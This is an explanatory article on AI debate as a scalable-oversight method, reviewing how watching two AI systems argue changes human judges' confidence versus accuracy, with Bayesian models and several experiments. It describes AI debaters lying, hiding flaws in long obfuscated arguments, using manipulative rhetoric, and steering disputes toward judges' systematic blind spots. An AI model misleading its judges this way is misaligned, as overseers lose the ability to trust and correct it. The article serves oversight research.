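# How watching AI systems disagree affects human trust, whether or not the answer is right

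## The question, and how trust is measured apart from accuracy

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks an answer. AI safety researchers proposed it in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, their term for ways people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems. A human judge finishes a debate with an answer and some degree of certainty about it, and either can change without the other.

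*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which a judge became more confident after switching to the wrong answer. The judge, who had skeptical views about COVID-19, read the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The judge marked it false, which matched the data set's expert-verified label, with a confidence of 53 out of 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, then argued over the claim for three rounds. The system defending it cited a study of British blood donors in which 43% of the men had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a clinical trial, compared with 29% of the women. Its opponent replied that antibodies fade faster in men. The judge asked whether the men's higher levels were initial or lasting, and the defending system answered that the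 claim concerned only initial levels. At the end the judge switched to "true", with a confidence of 78, and wrote that the defending system won "hands down".

The judge paid attention to the arguments, noticing the losing system's concession that men may produce more antibodies at first and holding it against that side. Rahman and colleagues also printed a session in which the judge reached the right answer. That judge, who had mainstream views, at first rejected the true claim that most recovered patients make antibodies, with confidence 61, then accepted it after the debate with confidence 85. This 24-point rise was almost as large as the 25-point rise of the first judge, who reached the wrong answer.

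Two transcripts establish nothing about judges in general, but they illustrate the worry that watching AI systems disagree may make people more confident in a conclusion whether or not it is right. The strict version of this claim is that confidence grows just as much around wrong answers as around right ones. A milder version, which could hold even if evidence refuted the strict one, is that confidence grows more around right answers but still grows more than accuracy does.

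### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit on training AI systems by human feedback. The method works when a person can tell good behavior from bad, and it can fail when the task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Their remedy is a game:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The answers may coincide.
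3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins, on an instruction such as to favor whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner takes the reward. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to maximize its chance of winning.

Once training is over, users can stop at the second step and simply take the answer.

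Suppose two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations, but does not need one if each agent reliably finds the most damaging objection to its rival's answer. Irving and colleagues add that the debate should stop when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels able to decide. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska after the passport objection, so the design does not treat the judge's certainty as a sign that the truth has come out.

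The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honest argument is the winning strategy, and agents trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues draw an optimistic analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, but don't present it as a result about people. An idealized judge who can run only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one agent's answers. By refereeing a perfectly played debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger. Their one experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random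 pixels to 88.9% when two opposed agents picked them.

Irving and colleagues treat whether the premise holds for human judges as an empirical question, and they give belief bias as a reason for doubt. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge believes may be hard to defeat. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that the difficulty also depends on the question being debated. The most convincing answer is also the most accurate when the debate is over the solution to some algebraic equations, but a compelling lie may beat the correct answer when it is over which of two immigration policies does more good.

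Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments to settle the matter. They describe debate as an amplifier that may lead a judge who is biased but willing to adjust to better answers than they could reach alone, and a judge who welcomes misleading evidence to worse ones. Since the language models of the time could not sustain a debate, they proposed that people play the debaters, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. They had tried this informally with a question from theoretical computer science. Even the layperson who was present throughout picked the lying debater, because of a simple misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed.

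Language models can now act as debaters, and experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In their 2018 design, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be free to choose what they argue for, so that none would have to lie. Most of the later experiments instead assign the sides, regardless of what the systems would answer if asked, to test whether the truth wins against a determined opponent.

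### Confidence, trust, reliance and legitimacy

The word "trust" loosely covers three things that a debate might change in a person. Confidence is how likely a person thinks it is that their own answer is right. Trust, in the narrower sense, is an attitude toward a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work draws on, treat it as roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's advice. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, which is the position of a judge facing a more capable AI.

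Trust guides whom people rely on but does not determine it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their instructors and teaching assistants more than AI systems, yet turned to the AI systems more because asking a person had social drawbacks. An observer also cannot infer trust from behavior. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted hundreds of thousands of replies to AI chatbots into accepting, checking and challenging, and they caution that a user who simply carries on may privately believe anything. Studies do not always label trust consistently either. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), some experimenters measure trust by asking how confident users are that the AI is right about a particular question, which others would report as confidence.

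Whether reliance leads to good decisions depends on when it happens. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured these errors directly and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their example is a person who accepts everything a highly accurate system suggests. This person trusts the system and gets good results, but is merely complying and will accept its advice just as readily when it is wrong.

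With a single AI adviser, researchers can measure whether a person follows the advice. In a debate, the judge always sides with one system against another, so "following the AI" is no longer a meaningful measure. Researchers can still count how often judges give up a right answer for a wrong one that a debater defended. Trust also becomes ambiguous, since a judge might see both debaters as advocates who would say anything to win and still trust the debate process.

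Perceived legitimacy is a separate concept, meaning people's belief that a decision was properly made and should be accepted. A person can think a decision mistaken and still accept it because both sides had a hearing, which is why researchers studied adversarial procedure in courts long before anyone proposed it for AI. The audience here is often spectators, who watch or read the exchange but have no decision to make. A judge has to commit to an answer and, in the study by Rahman and colleagues, justify it in writing. Nearly all experiments on AI debate use judges, and debate may not affect spectators' confidence in the same way.

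### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging whether someone is too confident requires a standard for how confident they should be. The usual standard is calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people say they are 80% confident, they are right 80% of the time.

The Brier score turns this into a number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If a person gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right, each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If the person had given the same ten answers at 60% confidence, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.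 The score improves because 60% is how often the person was right.

When a person states the same confidence *c* every time and is right in a share *h* of cases, the score splits into two parts:

(*c* − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*)

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.04 at 80% confidence and would be zero at 60%. The second part depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 here. Our overconfident person therefore scores 0.28. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better, even though the overconfident person was right more often than not.

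A person who says they are 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which answers to believe. That requires higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, which psychologists call discrimination. Both calibration and discrimination matter for oversight. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges for probabilities so that a judge who had learned nothing useful from a debate could report low confidence. They argue that debate can still work when judges are often unsure, provided debaters cannot exploit them into being confidently wrong.

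Some studies don't ask for probabilities. Rahman and colleagues had judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on true-or-false questions, and counted ratings up to 40 as low. If these ratings were probabilities, a judge who answered "true" with a confidence of 40 should have answered "false". The ratings must therefore express something vaguer than a probability, and a Brier score that treats them as probabilities calls for some caution.

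### Testing whether confidence depends on being right

One way to test whether confidence rises regardless of accuracy is to hold accuracy equal across conditions and vary only what people see. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The researchers designed the task so that the system was right 75% of the time, whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted. Participants who could see the two agree followed the advice more often, though it was no more likely to be correct. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect on confidence itself. Longer AI explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did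 not improve accuracy.

This method can show that a display affects people's trust by itself, but not that people are foolish to let it. Outside the laboratory, two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right than two that conflict, so participants may have been applying a sensible rule that the experimenters had made useless.

Another method is to compare responses on right and wrong trials. Rahman and colleagues grouped their sessions by whether the judge was right before the exchange and whether the judge was right after it, then measured the change in confidence within each group. They did this for debate and for the usual comparison, consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the same kind of judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence grew by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after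 debate. This method directly measures the worrying outcome, in which people grow more confident in a wrong answer. But experimenters do not choose which judges end up wrong, and people tend to err on harder questions, so a gap between right and wrong trials, or the absence of one, may be due to the questions and not to the exchange.

Random assignment avoids that problem. In the consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues, the AI system argued for an answer picked at random, so it was equally likely to defend the right answer or the wrong one. If judges become equally sure in both cases, the system's persuasiveness does not depend on whether its answer is true. The method suits consultancy better than debate, because a debate between a right and a wrong answer always includes a defender of each, which leaves only details such as speaking order to randomize. The method is also less realistic,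 since an adviser that is wrong half the time is much worse than the AI systems people ordinarily consult.

A rise in confidence can be an improvement if accuracy rises too. A person who is right half the time and states 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25. If a debate raises both accuracy and confidence to 80%, the score improves to 0.16, partly because of the extra confidence. If confidence rises to 80% but accuracy stays at 50%, the score worsens to 0.34. Confidence rises by the same amount in both cases, so measuring it alone cannot distinguish them.

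In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, one true and one false, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating before and after a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so these judges had some reason to feel surer afterwards. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% of all post-debate answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. This is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that confidence is unrelated to the truth, but it fits the milder claim that confidence can exceed accuracy. If the ratings mean anything like probabilities, people who put their chances at 85% or better were wrong a quarter of the time.

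## What a rational observer can learn from watching two AI systems disagree

Someone who watches two AI systems argue can check the arguments, or can note which side won and ask how often the winning side is right. The second method is cruder, but it may be the only one open to a person who cannot follow the subject. It also gives an exact standard for that person's confidence, which should match how often the winning side is right.

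### How far a win should move an observer

The standard comes from Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Suppose the true side wins a share *q* of debates, whichever side that is. A true answer then wins with probability *q* and a false one with probability 1 − *q*, so a win multiplies the odds on an answer by the ratio of the two:

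odds after the win = odds before the debate × *q*/(1 − *q*)

If the observer starts out thinking the two answers equally likely, the prior odds are 1 and the right confidence in the winning answer is *q*. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were 57.6% accurate after debate, which suggests a *q* of about 0.58, so an observer should be about 58% sure of the winning answer. An observer who believes that the truth wins 80% of debates will be 80% sure, which is 22 points too high.

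If the real *q* is 0.50, the ratio is 1 and the debate's result provides no information about which answer is right. The same observer still ends up 80% sure of whichever side wins, because their confidence depends only on the *q* they believe in. They apply Bayes' rule correctly, and their only mistake is the value of *q* they started with. The result of a single debate can't correct that mistake. They would need to learn the right answers to many past debates, which is often impossible for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

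A win should reverse an observer's opinion only when *q* is greater than their earlier confidence in the losing answer. Take someone who is 70% sure of answer A and then sees B win. If *q* is 0.58, they should still be 63% sure of A. If they believe *q* is 0.80, they should switch to B and be 63% sure of that. The formula also assumes that the win is separate evidence from the opinion. A judge who declares B the winner partly because B seemed likely from the start, and then treats the win as further support for B, counts the same belief twice.

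A single value of *q* can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about detective stories, many of them with manipulative rhetoric on one side. The judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. At those rates, the first speaker wins 63% of debates when right and 59% when wrong, so a win should raise an observer's confidence that the first speaker is right from 50% to only about 52%. Choosing the speaking order at random would be fair to both debaters, but the observer would still learn almost nothing from the result. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order makes a large difference.

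### Assigned and unforced disagreement

People often take disagreement between experts as a sign that a question is open. Whether that makes sense for AI systems depends on why they disagree. When the protocol assigns the sides, the systems will disagree even about well-established facts. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, some debaters had to argue in line with the view that humans have never built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Since the two systems were certain to disagree, their disagreement is no evidence about how uncertain the question is.

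When two AI systems disagree without being assigned sides, their disagreement can be evidence that the question is hard. Suppose two AI advisers answer yes-or-no questions separately. Half of the questions are easy, and each adviser gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and each gets 60% right. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones. An observer who sees them disagree should therefore raise the probability that the question is hard from 50% to 83%. If the advisers had been assigned opposing sides, the probability should stay at 50%, because they would disagree on every question.

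A person who doesn't know that the sides were assigned may at first be too doubtful about a settled question, because two capable systems appear to disagree about it. They may then become too confident in the winner, because they think it prevailed over a system that really held the opposite view. The original 2018 design is less misleading in this respect because the agents choose their own answers. But an agent trained to win still picks the answer it can best defend to its judge, which may not be the one it would give if asked privately.

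A judge learns nothing from a debater's assurance that its answer is right if the debater would have said the same thing about a wrong answer. The judge can learn from something the debater could not have produced as easily for the other side, such as a calculation the judge can repeat. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a report on debates over code and logic problems, recommends finding out whether judges use a critique to verify something or merely take the critic's word for it. It also recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic without that advantage may have little to show the judge.

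### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two advisers is informative when they could easily have disagreed. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (49/58). When they disagree, exactly one is right and the observer can't tell which, so confidence in either answer should fall to 50%.

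If the advisers make identical errors, they always agree and are right 70% of the time, the same as either alone, so their agreement adds no evidence. If one adviser copies the other in half of cases and answers independently in the rest, they agree 79% of the time and are right in about 75% of those cases. So advisers who agree more often may give weaker evidence each time they agree.

Agreement can even count against a conclusion. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models courts that a powerful outsider may have forced to agree. A court captured this way produces unanimous agreement, so the best defense is a rule that does not convict when all the judges agree.

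Two AI systems are unlikely to make independent errors, especially if they are copies of one model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing research may make correlated errors because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training processes and data. An overall assessment of a system's safety could be badly wrong if it misjudges these correlations, even when no single piece of evidence is wrong.

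Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, examined the problem with three agents built on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Chat, which had to decide whether a text supported a claim. The agents acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and each answered twice, the second time after reading the others' arguments. Their second arguments added little new, and their errors were strongly correlated. Their final confidence correlated at 0.69 with their earlier confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. When they reported at least 90% confidence, they were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% when they reported between 60% and 70%. Ji describes a limit on such exchanges, which is that agents with the same model and evidence can point out details that others overlooked but cannot supply a source that none of them has. Ji's agents were working toward a joint verdict,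 but the same limit applies to debaters competing for a judge's vote.

When two debating AI systems share errors, one system's failure to object is weaker evidence that the other's claim is true. Suppose a debater makes a claim that the observer considers 50% likely to be true, and the opponent does not object. If the opponent would catch a false claim 80% of the time and never objects to a true one, its silence should raise the observer's confidence to 83%. But if both systems would have learned the same falsehood in training, the opponent would stay silent whether or not the claim was true, and the observer's confidence should remain at 50%. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the observer cannot use it to tell which case applies.

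### Economic models of competing advocates

Economists had already asked when competition between interested parties, such as lawyers or lobbyists, informs the person who has to decide. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examined parties whose information is verifiable, so they can withhold it but cannot lie about it. Competition may then be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated, understands what there is to know and knows what the party wants.

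A seller whose car has a certified quality score from 1 to 10 can choose whether to show the buyer the certificate. A sophisticated buyer is suspicious if the seller withholds it, so a seller with a 10 will show it. The best car that a silent seller could have is then a 9, so a seller with a 9 will show the certificate too, and so on down the scale. This reasoning fails if the buyer naively assumes that a car is average when the seller withholds its certificate. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

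Competition reveals more when the parties' interests are opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this is because some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between two answers meets this condition if one of them is right, since the debater defending it gains by proving it. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove a stronger result about persuaders with exactly opposed interests who choose what tests to run. With two possible answers, the truth comes out fully in every equilibrium (every situation in which no persuader could do better by changing strategy), as long as at least one of them cares how much the decision maker learns. *q* would then be 1, but the model assumes that the persuaders have access to tests that can settle the question and that the decision maker interprets the results perfectly.

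Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can decide which party has to prove its case.

Suppose A and B defend different answers that are equally likely to be true. When A's answer is true, A can prove it 80% of the time, but when B's is true, B can prove it only 40% of the time. If neither offers a proof, the arbitrator should rule for B, because A would have been more likely to find a proof if its answer were true. This arbitrator is wrong only when A is right but has no proof, which happens in 10% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finds a proof 60% of the time and otherwise guesses is wrong in 20% of cases. In this example, the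 advantage of hearing both sides disappears if A and B are equally likely to find a proof. Two copies of the same model may be equally able, but the question can still favor one of them. For example, a debater can prove that a program has a bug by pointing to it, while proving that there is none may be much harder.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied how to motivate the search for evidence. In their model, the decision maker can reward investigators only according to the decision. A single investigator who has found a good argument for one side has little reason to look for one on the other side, because the two might cancel out and leave the decision as it would have been if the investigator had done nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes its way, both have reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to rewards for the information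 itself, concludes that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial agents. AI debate uses the same incentive when it rewards a debater for winning. But an advocate will hide evidence that hurts its case, so the judge depends on the opponent to find it.

Other assumptions are less favorable to debate. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favorable evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages a whole sample. The parties are better informed and the investigator is impartial, and neither method is always better.

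### Arguments too long to check

These models assume the decision maker has enough time to examine everything the parties present. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* includes a model in which the debaters can reveal only a limited number of facts. Each debater reveals its strongest facts, and the judge updates on each one by Bayes' rule. When the facts are independent evidence, the judge's final error depends on how much evidence each side has left unrevealed when the debate ends.

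Suppose the true answer has ten facts in its favor, each of which doubles its odds, while the false answer has only two, each of which multiplies its odds by four. A judge who began at even odds and saw all twelve facts would be more than 98% sure of the truth. If each side can reveal only two facts, the true answer's odds are multiplied by 4 and the false answer's by 16. The judge ends up 80% sure of the false answer, despite weighing every fact correctly. A more sophisticated judge would consider what else each side could have said, but would need to know roughly how much evidence was left.

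The same paper gives an example of a judge whose confidence is high throughout but means very little. The debate is about whether an object has an odd or even number of certain rare features. Each time a debater reveals one, the answer flips, and the judge becomes very confident of the new answer because another feature is unlikely. If the object has all of the features, the judge confidently switches sides with every turn and ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last. The judge has not reasoned badly, since such objects are rare, but a spectator would be wrong to take the judge's final confidence as a sign that the debate was decisive.

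A debater may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to show the judge where. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) addresses this problem in recursive debates, where the debaters break a hard question into easier ones. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that its opponent cannot find the false one. If one of 100 steps is false and the opponent can only pick a step at random for the judge to check, the argument will survive 99% of the time. A sound argument would always survive. An observer who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should therefore be only slightly more confident after seeing it survive, but one who assumes that the opponent would have found any flaw will be certain that it is sound.

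### Systematic errors by judges

The person doing the check can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human performs the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim will pass one check at most 15% of the time, and three checks at most about 0.3% of the time, as long as the failures are independent. But if the human misunderstands the claim in the same way each time, further checks will not remove that 5%.

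Adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes. If seven judges are each right 58% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 67% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it will still be right 58% of the time. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and instructed some of them to hold false beliefs about the topic. Panels of three voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, which was not a significant improvement. When most of the panel held the false belief, voting did not correct the error.

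Human judges may share errors too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the human judgments on which AI training depends remain "strikingly under-examined". Their five bottlenecks in human supervision include biased judgment and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. They argue for more research but don't estimate how often judges are wrong.

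A judge with a low average error rate could still be wrong in most debates, according to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, another publication from the institute. The judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win could learn to steer their disputes toward that 1%. The rate at which the winning answer is right, *q*, could then fall well below 0.5. If *q* were 0.20, an observer who knew this would be 80% sure of the losing answer. An observer who believed *q* was 0.80 would be 80% sure of the winning answer but right only 20% of the time.

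## Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AI systems

Only experiments can show how often the true side wins a debate and how sure real judges are of the winner. The earliest ones had people write the arguments, as Irving and Askell had suggested. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a version with two turns.

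Results improved when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy under this condition in experiments by Michael and colleagues. They also report that Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, especially when the models had been optimized to persuade. According to Rahman and colleagues, the human judges in that experiment answered correctly up to 88% of the time. Verified quotations help a judge who doesn't know the subject, because a debater with the wrong answer has to find a real passage that seems to support it.

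In many real disputes, the judge has no verified quotations and often already has an opinion. Three newer experiments come closer to these conditions, and the judges in all three reported how confident they were.

### Three experiments with AI debaters

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with strong opinions by surveying 650 people about COVID-19, and recruited 68. Half had mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not consult these pages themselves. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. In the version they published at the NeurIPS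 conference, they added human judgments of climate claims and found that debate had an advantage over consultancy of 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people had weaker opinions, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general view, and then ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. About half of the judges started with the false general view. Each judge read one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each wrote three speeches of up to 100 words. Of the 507 people in the five experiments,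 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about, and another 80 went through consultancy.

Liu and colleagues used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 judges read one debate of six speeches, without seeing the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the right side. One system used manipulative rhetoric in 64 of the 68 debates, and in half of those it was the system accusing the culprit. Neither system used it in the other four.

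Average results before and after each kind of exchange were as follows:

| Experiment | Exchange | Right before | Right after | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | Brier score 0.272 before, 0.231 after |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | Brier score 0.266 before, 0.335 after |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Mean rating 58.2 before, 67.9 after |
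| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | Mean rating 57.4 before, 73.4 after |
| Liu and colleagues | Debate | Not asked | About half | Rated once, after the debate |

### Where debate's advantage in accuracy comes from

In both experiments that included consultancy, judges became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges who were right to begin with. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 18 of the 41 judges who started with the right answer gave it up after consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after debate. Judges who started with the wrong answer were no more likely to switch to the right one after debate (19 of 54) than after consultancy (16 of 39).

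Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. When the researchers grouped all judges by their initial confidence, debate did not correct wrong answers significantly more often than consultancy at any confidence level.

The consultancy sessions, in which only one AI system advised the judge, suggest why. When the system argued for the truth against a judge who was wrong, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood against a judge who was right, it still succeeded 51% of the time. In a debate, the judge would also have heard objections to the system's argument.

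The accuracy results in the experiment by Carro and colleagues are uncertain. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, which is not clearly better than guessing, and their 9-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that many more people switched to the right answer than away from it. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

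The way judges were selected complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy in the study by Rahman and colleagues. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and perhaps more careful. Their accuracy before the exchange was only about 2 points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims, but careful people may benefit more from any exchange. Debate's lead was also much smaller among skeptics, at 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

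### How much more confident judges became

After debate, the judges recruited by Carro and colleagues were on average 9.7 points more confident and 16.3 points more accurate. After consultancy, confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. If the confidence ratings are treated as probabilities, judges were overconfident by 17 points before debate and 10 points after it, compared with 6 points before consultancy and 25 points after it.

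The average for debate hides a difference in accuracy between two groups of judges. Those who started with the true general view were right 70% of the time after the debate, with a mean confidence of 66. Those who started with the false view were right 44% of the time, with a mean confidence of 70. Confidence rose significantly in both groups. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the 4-point difference in confidence means little, but no one could have told from confidence alone which group was more accurate.

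Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered the question that the debate was about. But their mean confidence was 57, compared with 68. About half of this gap existed before the debate. The rest may be because reading a debate about a statement makes people more confident about it without making them more accurate. This comparison is weak evidence because the two groups were small and answered different questions, but it comes closer to isolating the effect than any other result in these experiments.

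Further discussion also raised confidence more than accuracy. Some judges then discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their mean confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63%. Others joined a chat in which two AI systems again argued for opposite statements, but these judges were not told they were talking to AI. Their confidence rose from 71 to 76, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. From before the debate to the end of the chat, this second group gained about 13 points in confidence and 7 in accuracy.

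Rahman and colleagues also report better Brier scores after debate than after consultancy, but part of the improvement after debate comes from better accuracy. People who are right 63.2% of the time and always state 63.2% confidence would score 0.233, and at 70.1% they would score 0.210. This difference of 0.023 is a little over half of the 0.041 improvement, and the remaining 0.018 came from confidence that matched the answers better. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, so nearly all of the worsening in its score, 0.066 out of 0.069, came from confidence.

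If every judge had stated 70% after every debate, the score would have been 0.210, better than the 0.231 from their actual ratings. The judges were overconfident after both kinds of exchange, especially when they gave ratings above 80%.

### Whether the most confident judges were right

Even if judges are too confident on average, their confidence ratings may still help separate right answers from wrong ones. The ratings did so to some extent in Carro and colleagues' pooled debate and deliberation sample, where answers given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one more percentage point of accuracy, and 27.6% of the answers met it.

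The researchers also tested this by sorting judges of the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups. Voting may have helped here, but weighting the votes by confidence added almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy did not differ meaningfully with judges' confidence. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. In the manipulated debates, the odds that a judge sided with the manipulative debater rose by 19% with each point of confidence, though this trend was barely statistically significant. The judges rated their confidence only once, so it is unclear whether the debate made them more confident or whether confident people were easier to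 sway.

Experience did not help either. Judges who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who said they did not. Among judges who explained their choice in writing, those whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In one story the gap was 85% to 25%. But almost nobody cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories, so part of the overall gap comes from differences in difficulty between the stories.

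### Manipulative rhetoric and speaking order

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that manipulative rhetoric moved judges 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The facts of the story stayed the same, so judges were responding to how a debater presented its case.

Few judges could tell that a debater was manipulating them. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without manipulation. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Yet they were no more accurate, which makes sense because the manipulative side was right half the time. Distrusting a debater for its style protects judges from manipulation but also leads them to reject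 true answers.

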